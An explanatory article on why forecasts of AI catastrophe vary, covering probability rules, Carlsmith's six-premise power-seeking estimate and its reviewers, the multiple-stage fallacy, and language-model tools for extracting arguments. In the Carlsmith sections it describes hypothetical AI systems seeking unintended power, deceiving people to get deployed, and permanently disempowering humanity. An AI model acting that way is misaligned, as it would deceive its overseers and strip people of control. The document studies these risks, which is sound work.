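# Why AI Catastrophe Is Hard to Forecast: Finding the Arguments, Estimating Their Probabilities and Combining Them

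## What a forecast of AI catastrophe has to put together

Forecasting AI catastrophe means estimating the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, usually by a date decades away, such as 2070 or 2100. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters give this probability as a percentage, which people in the field have nicknamed p(doom). Politicians and journalists quote these percentages when they argue about how seriously to take the danger.

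Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary enormously. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by the news site Axios in September 2026, lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It gives no number from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, only his view that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gave 10% to 20% and added that anyone who offers such a figure is guessing. Why do informed people disagree so much, and why can nobody show which of them is right?

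Estimating p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, involves three tasks. The forecaster has to find the propositions (statements that are either true or false) that bear on the outcome, such as "AI systems able to plan strategically will exist by 2070". The forecaster then has to give each proposition a probability and combine the probabilities into one consistent estimate. Plenty of people who state a p(doom) do all of this in their heads, or skip it. Splitting the question into smaller propositions on paper, which forecasters call decomposition, at least shows where two people disagree.

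### A toy forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. She writes down three propositions and some made-up numbers:

- **Powerful AI.** AI systems that plan strategically and outdo people at most important tasks exist by 2070. She says 0.6.
- **Wrong goals.** Supposing such systems exist, at least one of them seeks power that its makers never meant it to have. She says 0.3.
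- **Lost control.** Supposing both of those, people fail to stop it and the result is an existential catastrophe by 2070. She says 0.2.

Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

A colleague then points out that she has left out the possibility that an AI system does exactly what its owners want, and they want a weapon that kills everyone. She decides that if any step in her own chain fails, there is still a 1% chance of catastrophe by this or some other route. Her total becomes 0.036 + 0.964 × 0.01, or about 4.6%, which is more than a quarter higher than before. She cannot know how many other routes she has missed.

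Estimating the probabilities is no easier. A more worried friend uses her three propositions and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 24%. A calmer friend gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.4%. The friends differ by at most a factor of six on any one proposition, but their final answers differ by a factor of sixty.

Combining the estimates takes only multiplication, but it is easy to multiply the wrong numbers. Her 0.2 for lost control assumes a world that already contains powerful AI with the wrong goals. Without that assumption, her probability that people will lose control of a power-seeking AI in this way by 2070 is 0.036, because it can happen only if the earlier steps happen too. If she mistakenly uses 0.036 in the multiplication, she gets 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.036, or about 0.65%, which counts her doubts about the earlier steps twice.

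### The rules the numbers have to obey

Her 0.6 is a subjective probability, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It means she is as confident of the proposition as she would be of drawing a red ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls are red. A car insurer can calculate an observed frequency, such as the share of a city's drivers who had accidents last year, but she has no comparable record of past centuries from which to calculate the chance of powerful AI.

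A conditional probability is the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(A|B), read as "the probability of A given B". The chance that a stranger is carrying an umbrella may be 10% on an average day and 70% given rain. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to get the probability that several things are all true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

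That is the multiplication in the toy forecast, with each number supposing everything before it.

When a question can go either way, the law of total probability adds up the cases. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example from a 2023 project in which they brought together forecasters who disagreed about the danger. A worried forecaster puts 25% on an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. She also has in mind a crux, a question whose answer would noticeably change her estimate, and she gives it a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would bring her down to 6.2%, and a no would push her up to 29.7%. The cases add back up to where she started:

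0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.2% + 23.8% = 25%

A set of probabilities that obeys all these rules is coherent. If the same forecaster had said 40% after a yes and 30% after a no, while keeping her 25% overall, she would be incoherent, since no weighted average of 40% and 30% equals 25%. People easily make this kind of mistake when they answer the questions on different days. But coherence is a weak requirement, since Yampolskiy's 99.99% and a sceptic's 0.1% can each belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

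### What counts as a catastrophe

A coherent forecast must also give a broad event at least as high a probability as any narrower event inside it. Someone who puts 10% on AI killing a tenth of humanity must put at least 10% on something killing a tenth of humanity. So it matters which event a study asks about, and the main studies ask about different ones.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed published AI researchers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament held in 2022. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). In a study the University of Queensland announced in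 2026, experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk.

| Study | What counts |
|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| Karger and colleagues | Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years. Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or unrecoverable collapse: world output under $1 trillion a year, or fewer than a million people, for at least a million years |
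| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years |
| University of Queensland | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights |

These events are not simply broader and narrower versions of one another. A future in which AI systems run everything and eight billion people live in comfort with no say over what happens would count for Grace and colleagues if it were permanent, but not for Rosenberg and colleagues. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe in the tournament, but not for Rosenberg and colleagues if the survivors rebuilt. The Covid-19 pandemic killed several times the Queensland study's threshold of a million people, while Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would meet the tournament's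 10% threshold.

The same experts' estimates vary widely with the definition of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

Public statements define catastrophe even more loosely. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means literally everyone on the planet dying. Other people who quote a p(doom) include the collapse of civilisation, or humanity losing control of its own society. These differences in definition must explain some of the gap between public estimates, but they can't explain most of it, because the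 two camps that Rosenberg and colleagues recruited used the same written definition and still finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%.

### Where the numbers come from

A forecaster who has chosen an outcome to forecast needs a basis for her probabilities. She can take the inside view and reason from the mechanism of the case, or take the outside view and look at how similar cases turned out. To forecast how long a kitchen renovation will take, she could add up the days for plumbing, tiling and so on (the inside view), or check how long her neighbours' renovations took (the outside view). The neighbours' renovations are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one.

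Both views work for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast this case with AI. They argue that there is no tested theory of how AI development and its governance will go. They also consider the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, and find that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI existential risk.

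Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events in general. He points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but one could also treat it as a failed negotiation or as a state leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but think extinction by AI is far more unusual. The forecasters in the 2023 project did find reference classes, but they found opposite ones. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, often died out once humans arrived. Both are sensible outside views, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

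Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they repeated that the problem is specific to existential risk from AI, where the numbers do not come from a validated model or method.

### Why nobody can check the forecast in the usual way

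In most fields a shaky basis would matter less, because forecasters build up a track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

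Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be scored yet, because the event has not happened and most of the questions won't resolve until 2050 or 2100. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. We would also learn little from survival about which forecasts were accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, the second forecaster gets the better score, but that would happen nine times in ten even if 10% were exactly right.

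Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection has force for forecasts of extinction, because there is only one case to check them against. One dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain either, but weather forecasts can be checked against thousands of other days.

Long waits for outcomes might be manageable on their own. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, and on some questions, including the effects of Covid-19 policies, it has worked as well as ordinary scoring. But forecasters may still not be good at this subject, even if they have done well on others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a neighbouring problem, predicting when AI will match people at most valuable work, and warns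 that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no evidence on how much weight each kind of skill should get.

Rare events bring a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event on their lists, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them faithfully. G does too, except that G gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They find that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G.

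The test needs a trillion questions largely because F and G answer different ones, so luck in which questions each of them got outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. Only one in a hundred of those concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need fewer than a thousand. That is a big test, but people could run it on floods, bankruptcies or coups. It would show who exaggerates the chance of those events, but whether the same person also exaggerates the chance of an AI catastrophe would remain a matter of judgment.

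## A worked case: Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

The toy forecast in the last section has a real counterpart in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), probably the best-known explicit estimate of its kind. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the danger into six propositions, put a probability on each and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Thirty-three other people have since reviewed the same six propositions, and most gave their own probabilities, so readers can see where they disagree.

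### The premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. A chess engine plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

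Here are the premises, with the probability he gives each one if all the earlier ones are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

1. Timelines (65%). It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%). There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially.
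4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment (40%). Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (95%). That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

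The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051.

Carlsmith's Alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build safe AI systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would still want to use. People often shorten it to "alignment is hard", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. But even if safe systems were very hard to build, the premise would be false if the unsafe ones were so plainly unsafe that nobody wanted to use them.

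Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord. It is close to the one in the toy forecast, so an outcome can count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

### Where the numbers came from

Carlsmith gives the most thought to the middle premises. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because machine learning selects systems that score well on tests without giving developers control over their objectives, or much understanding of them. But a system only has to behave safely on the inputs it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train hard against any power-seeking they see. He also doubts that unsafe systems will often look safe. A system could look safe by deliberately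 deceiving people, but only if it cares about being deployed and gains from the deception, and people will be watching for this. He puts the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems at 40%.

For High-impact failures, he reasons that if the earlier premises hold, someone will be tempted to deploy a dangerous system, and careful companies will feel pressure to keep up. But he also expects smaller failures to come first and put people on guard, and he notes that companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He gives Disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls well short of the end of human control, though he thinks a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble.

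Carlsmith gives less argument for the other premises. The 65% on Timelines is his own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He writes that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%.

The six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident, and a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith adds "a percentage point or two" for such cases and calls the adjustment especially unprincipled. His question excludes catastrophes in which AI helps the wrong people gain power, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power, so his figure is not a full p(doom).

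Carlsmith did not trust the total much either. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He noted that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but the report still gives his old numbers for the premises beside the new total.

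Carlsmith's numbers are careful but slightly inconsistent. In an appendix he compresses the argument into three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder in the sense above (35%), and the misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). That multiplies to 4.6%. The short version drops the long version's requirement of strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high as the long version's 5.1%. The gap is only rounding, and Carlsmith says that small differences are within the noise, but he had set out to make the versions agree.

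### What other people made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for criticism and their own probabilities. Twelve of them let it publish their answers, two anonymously. It later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, who first worked alone and then debated on a shared platform. The table gives the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

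| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% | 70% | over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 58% | 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% | 85% | 98% | 40% |
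| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | about 3% | over 77% | 1% |

(Nate Soares, who preferred the three-step version, counts only towards Timelines and the overall figure. The reviewer who gave under 0.1% on Catastrophe may have misread the premise.)

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall figure, and Soares the highest. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, more than three million times Thorstad's number. Thorstad is most sceptical about Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, where he thinks there is very little evidence for the danger. Another philosopher, David Wallace, gave 2% for a different reason. He put only 10% on Timelines, but 95% on High-impact failures if the earlier premises hold.

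The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is about 3%, but multiplying the six medians in the table gives about 9%. The software model that other researchers built on Carlsmith's premises similarly gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. The figures differ because most reviewers gave a low probability to at least one premise, but not to the same one. Wallace's 10% on Timelines greatly lowers his own total, as does one anonymous reviewer's 10% on High-impact failures, but neither has much effect on the median for its premise. The 3% better summarizes what the reviewers believed, because the 9% reflects none of their strongest doubts.

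For the superforecasters the discrepancy runs the other way. Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole conjunction was 1%.

The breakdown is most useful for finding where people disagree. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar failures by 2070 on Carlsmith's numbers and about 10% on the superforecasters', so they nearly agree up to that point. But the superforecasters put 5% on Disempowerment, where Carlsmith puts 40%. They also put only 40% on Catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics, where he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Comparing only the overall estimates, 5% and 1%, would not have shown any of this. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little in response. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far skill at short-range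 questions carries over to 2070.

Several reviewers did not use the premises as Carlsmith set them out. Kokotajlo gave probabilities for all six that multiply to 44%, but he kept his overall estimate at 65%. One anonymous reviewer wanted a simpler, less precise argument. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose estimate was 30%, objected that the premises are about avoiding a catastrophe, when it is harder to reach a state in which catastrophe has become very unlikely. Soares answered a short version of the argument and then attacked the method.

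### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's criticism draws on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares heads. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with 25% if the two remaining stages were still at 50% each.

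Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and finds three errors in it. First, forecasters don't fully assume the earlier steps have happened when they judge the later ones. Someone in August who imagines Trump winning the first four stages still pictures him as he seemed in August, but four wins would show that he was a far stronger candidate than they thought. Second, forecasters overlook other routes to the outcome. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make almost anything look unlikely.

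A low forecast in August may still have been reasonable. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the argument, places the more likely error in the last two stages, which Silver rated at 50% each even assuming Trump had won the first four. Keeping his first four numbers and replacing only the last two with the market's 74% gives an August forecast of 0.0625 × 0.74, or 4.6%, which is nearly three times his figure but still small.

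Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers that his probabilities were already conditional, and that the proposed alternative routes to revival are far less likely than the main one. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he defends the method because online businesses routinely use it to estimate how many visitors will buy something, and it works much better than guessing the final figure. This is a fair defence of multiplying in general, but it helps Carlsmith less, because businesses can count how many visitors pass each step, and there is no similar record of civilisations passing the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

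In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares worries that the numbers behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate come mostly from the multi-step format of the argument. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will assign something near 50% to every step, so an argument with *n* steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

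The reviews don't support that. Twelve people used much the same format and reached answers from 0.00002% to over 77%, so the format does not determine the answer. Carlsmith's total also did not rise when he halved the number of steps, although this is weak evidence, since he was trying to keep the versions consistent. Soares's three-step answer was 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. When he put quick numbers on all six premises, he got 69%, even though he was on guard against the fallacy. That eight-point drop suggests that the bias is real, but it is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

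### Correcting one premise

Carlsmith's failure to suppose the earlier steps may have affected his number for Disempowerment in particular. Soares thinks very few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so a world that had seen that much damage would probably go on to see everyone killed. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been thinking of revising his number to reflect it.

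Suppose, with made-up numbers, that once the first three premises are true the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a competent world, governments and companies respond well to early failures. The chance of trillion-dollar failures is 40%, and the chance that such failures grow into disempowerment is 20%. In an incompetent world, the chances are 90% and 60%. The averages over the two worlds are 65% for High-impact failures and 40% for Disempowerment, the same as Carlsmith's numbers.

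But 40% is the wrong number to multiply. Trillion-dollar failures happen more often in incompetent worlds, so anyone who supposes that they have happened should raise the probability of living in an incompetent world from 50% to 0.45/0.65, or 69%. The chance of disempowerment is then

0.69 × 60% + 0.31 × 20% = 48%

and the total goes from 5.1% to 6.1%.

The effect is larger if the two worlds differ more. Suppose trillion-dollar failures are certain in an incompetent world and 30% likely in a competent one, while disempowerment is 80% likely in the incompetent world and impossible in the competent one. The averages are still 65% and 40%, but the total is now 7.9%. If disempowerment were certain once the earlier premises held, the total would be 12.8%, the highest it can reach by changing this premise alone.

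Carlsmith may already have made some of this correction, since he said that things would look dire by that stage. He may also have made the same mistake elsewhere. If his figures for Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures were too low in the same proportion as in the first example, correcting all three would give just under 9%. So the fallacy could plausibly have lowered his estimate by a factor of up to about two. It can't explain why Soares's estimate is fifteen times higher, which is mostly because the two disagree about the world. Soares puts 95% on a version of Alignment difficulty, for instance, because he thinks the technical problem is very hard and expects civilisation to fail to learn from its warnings, as he believes it did with Covid-19. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that did change what governments allowed.

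The reviewers' answers suggest that a common factor is at work. The three reviewers most worried about Alignment difficulty gave 80%, 90% and 95% on Disempowerment, while the three least worried gave 0.5%, 30% and 75%. One premise is technical and the other is about whether people can regain control, so each reviewer's general outlook probably influenced both answers. Carlsmith suggests finding such factors and making them premises. His candidates include a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things.

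### Which outcome needs many things to go right?

Yudkowsky's other main complaint is that the estimate overlooks some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts that such routes account for anything close to half of the danger from power-seeking AI, because nearly any story of AI taking over includes his later premises anyway. Humanity can hardly lose control for good without being disempowered. Trillion-dollar damage is less certain, since an AI system could gain power quietly and legally, but Carlsmith thinks it comes with almost any such catastrophe. Even if the overlooked routes did account for half of the danger, his estimate would only rise from 5% to 10%.

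Soares objects that Carlsmith broke the wrong outcome into steps. On Carlsmith's list, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. Carlsmith also wrote versions in terms of survival, to counter the habit of giving low probabilities to any alarming claim. Soares considers these the same calculation, because humanity still needs only one lucky break. He offers a list on which humanity needs all three of the following to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says that the numbers are not his own and that he means only to show what such an argument feels like.

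Carlsmith answers that the list works only if survival requires all three conditions, and it surely doesn't. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. By the law of total probability, the forecast also depends on the chance of survival when at least one condition fails, which the list leaves out. Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold, which happens 22.5% of the time. If humanity has a 30% chance in the remaining cases, its overall chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. If it has a 90% chance in those cases, its overall chance is about 92%.

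Carlsmith's list has a similar but smaller gap, because an AI takeover would almost guarantee that his last premises are true, while survival wouldn't guarantee that any of Soares's conditions had been met. Making the list longer doesn't close the gap. Soares's fuller list requires the world to have a workable plan for using AI safely, researchers to foresee every lethal problem in time, and the organisations that build AI to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. The list gives his reasons for thinking that disaster is more than 90% likely. He accepts that these conditions are correlated, and that adding more can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competently humanity will handle AI.

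*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, makes the same point against the pessimists. The pessimist argues that two dozen things may change when an AI system becomes too powerful to correct, and that engineers can't get all of them right on the first try. The sceptic asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy that pessimists complain about. If 24 fixes each have an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 8%. If they all depend on whether the engineers understand the system, that chance could be close to 90%.

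One way to avoid this dispute is to use fewer steps. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do they will destroy humanity, and sorts the ways humanity could survive by which premise fails. If Carlsmith's APS systems count as extremely powerful, his estimates for the two premises are 65% and about 8%. This leaves little room for the multiple-stage fallacy, but the 8% is now a single guess covering incentives, alignment, warning shots and the recovery of control. Carlsmith warned that a short argument can hide how many things it needs to be true, and this one would hide the superforecasters' sharpest disagreement with him, which was over Disempowerment.

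## Analysis of texts: which arguments are in circulation and what they leave out

Carlsmith chose his six premises himself, and most of his reviewers worked with the list he gave them. A forecaster who wants a fuller list can look through what people have said and written about the danger. Nobody can read all of it, so researchers have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to extract the arguments from large bodies of text.

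### Eight years of one podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Guests include AI researchers, company heads and people who think AI will kill everyone. Conversations usually last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons.

Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then listed each conclusion in the summary with the premises that supported it. DeepSeek and Claude did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and settled the final version. The models also had to supply any unstated premise that the guest's argument needed. For example, Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, because that would be like writing the most complex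 software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

The guests drew 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically from about five premises each, and 76% of them rested on at least one unstated premise. A list of propositions copied from what people say would therefore miss part of most arguments.

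Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises into five types and examined where opposing arguments about existential risk diverge. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs reached contradictory conclusions. They then searched those pairs for clashing premises. A clash counts as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the speakers had settled all the others.

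| Type of premise | Example | Left unstated (all AI topics) | Share of premises (existential risk) | Share of root disagreements (existential risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards step by step | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
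| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of AI amounts to a perpetual safety machine | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk were over causes and forecasts. Disputes over facts were about half as common as expected from the number of factual premises. Guests nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so the claims people most often disagree about are fairly easy to miss.

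Two doctoral students checked the extraction by hand on 30 of the summaries. In November 2025 at least one of them had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments the models had found, and both found arguments the models had missed. By June 2026 the researchers had a new version, and both students accepted 196 of its 200 arguments without reservation. That is a good result, but the students used the same 30 summaries both times, and because a model had written the summaries, they could not notice anything the summaries had left out. The later steps are less certain. Both worker models found the same clash between two arguments about 74% of the time, so the percentages in the table are approximate, though the shortage of factual disputes is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors.

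A podcast also has limits that better software would not remove. One host picks the guests and may never consider inviting people who think the whole subject is silly. The guests were not answering one another, so some of the clashes might have disappeared in conversation, and an argument from 2018 can be paired with one from 2026. The unstated premises are the models' guesses about what a coherent speaker must have believed. Most importantly for a forecaster, the method can't find arguments that nobody made on the show, although it can find missing premises in the arguments that guests did make.

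### From a text to a network

Koçak and colleagues did not collect probabilities, so their map of the debate can't produce a forecast. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to take that further step. His software, AMTAIR, turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of propositions joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each proposition, and together the tables fix the probability of every combination. Researchers had already built such networks by hand, including one for Carlsmith's argument, but each took hundreds of hours. AMTAIR works in five steps:

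1. The software cleans up the text and picks out the passages that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the claims and decides which ones influence which. It writes them in a notation called ArgDown, with each effect above its causes.
3. The software works out which probabilities the network needs and writes a question for each. A claim with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes.
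4. A language model answers the questions from the text and adds the numbers, in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. It copies a probability if the writer gives one. Otherwise it translates, so that "very likely" becomes about 0.85 and "at least 30%" becomes a range from 0.3 to 1.
5. The software checks that the arrows don't form a loop, builds the network and draws it as an interactive diagram.

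One of Meyer's illustrations is a chain in which developing artificial general intelligence leads to rapid self-improvement, then power-seeking, then existential risk. He gives existential risk a probability of 0.65 if AI systems seek power and 0.001 if they don't. If the probability of power-seeking is 15%, the probability of existential risk is 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.85 × 0.001, or about 10%.

Meyer extracted the structure separately from the numbers because his first attempts to extract everything at once failed. About half the claims were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and the model produced a different structure each time.

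To see how much of this was due to the software, Meyer asked two people with experience of formal logic to do the same job by hand. They worked independently on a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI could add to existential risks. Their diagrams shared roughly 85% of the main causal links and about 70% of the claims, allowing for differences in wording. Their probabilities agreed much less, with a correlation of about 0.6 and gaps of up to 30 percentage points. Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could give the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

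The test was tiny, with two people and one paper, but a difference of that size matters. If an argument has three steps and the writer says "may" at each, a reader who takes "may" to mean 0.4 gets 0.4³, or 6%, while a reader who takes it to mean 0.7 gets 0.7³, or 34%. Their estimates of what the writer meant differ by a factor of more than five, before either has considered whether the writer is right.

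The comparison also shows only how far people agree with each other, not how accurate the software is. Meyer gives some accuracy figures in an appendix, but in the main text he says that a comprehensive test is still to come and describes only what it "would likely reveal". Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so some of AMTAIR's mistakes would probably disappear today, but the word "may" would still be vague.

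Readers can also differ about which propositions a text contains. Meyer imagines two experts reading the same two sentences, which say that advanced AI will probably seek self-preservation and resources, and that this could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One expert draws a chain of three claims and includes the lack of alignment in the middle one. The other draws five claims, with the failure of alignment as a separate cause. Both diagrams are fair, but only the second would lead a forecaster to estimate the probability that alignment fails.

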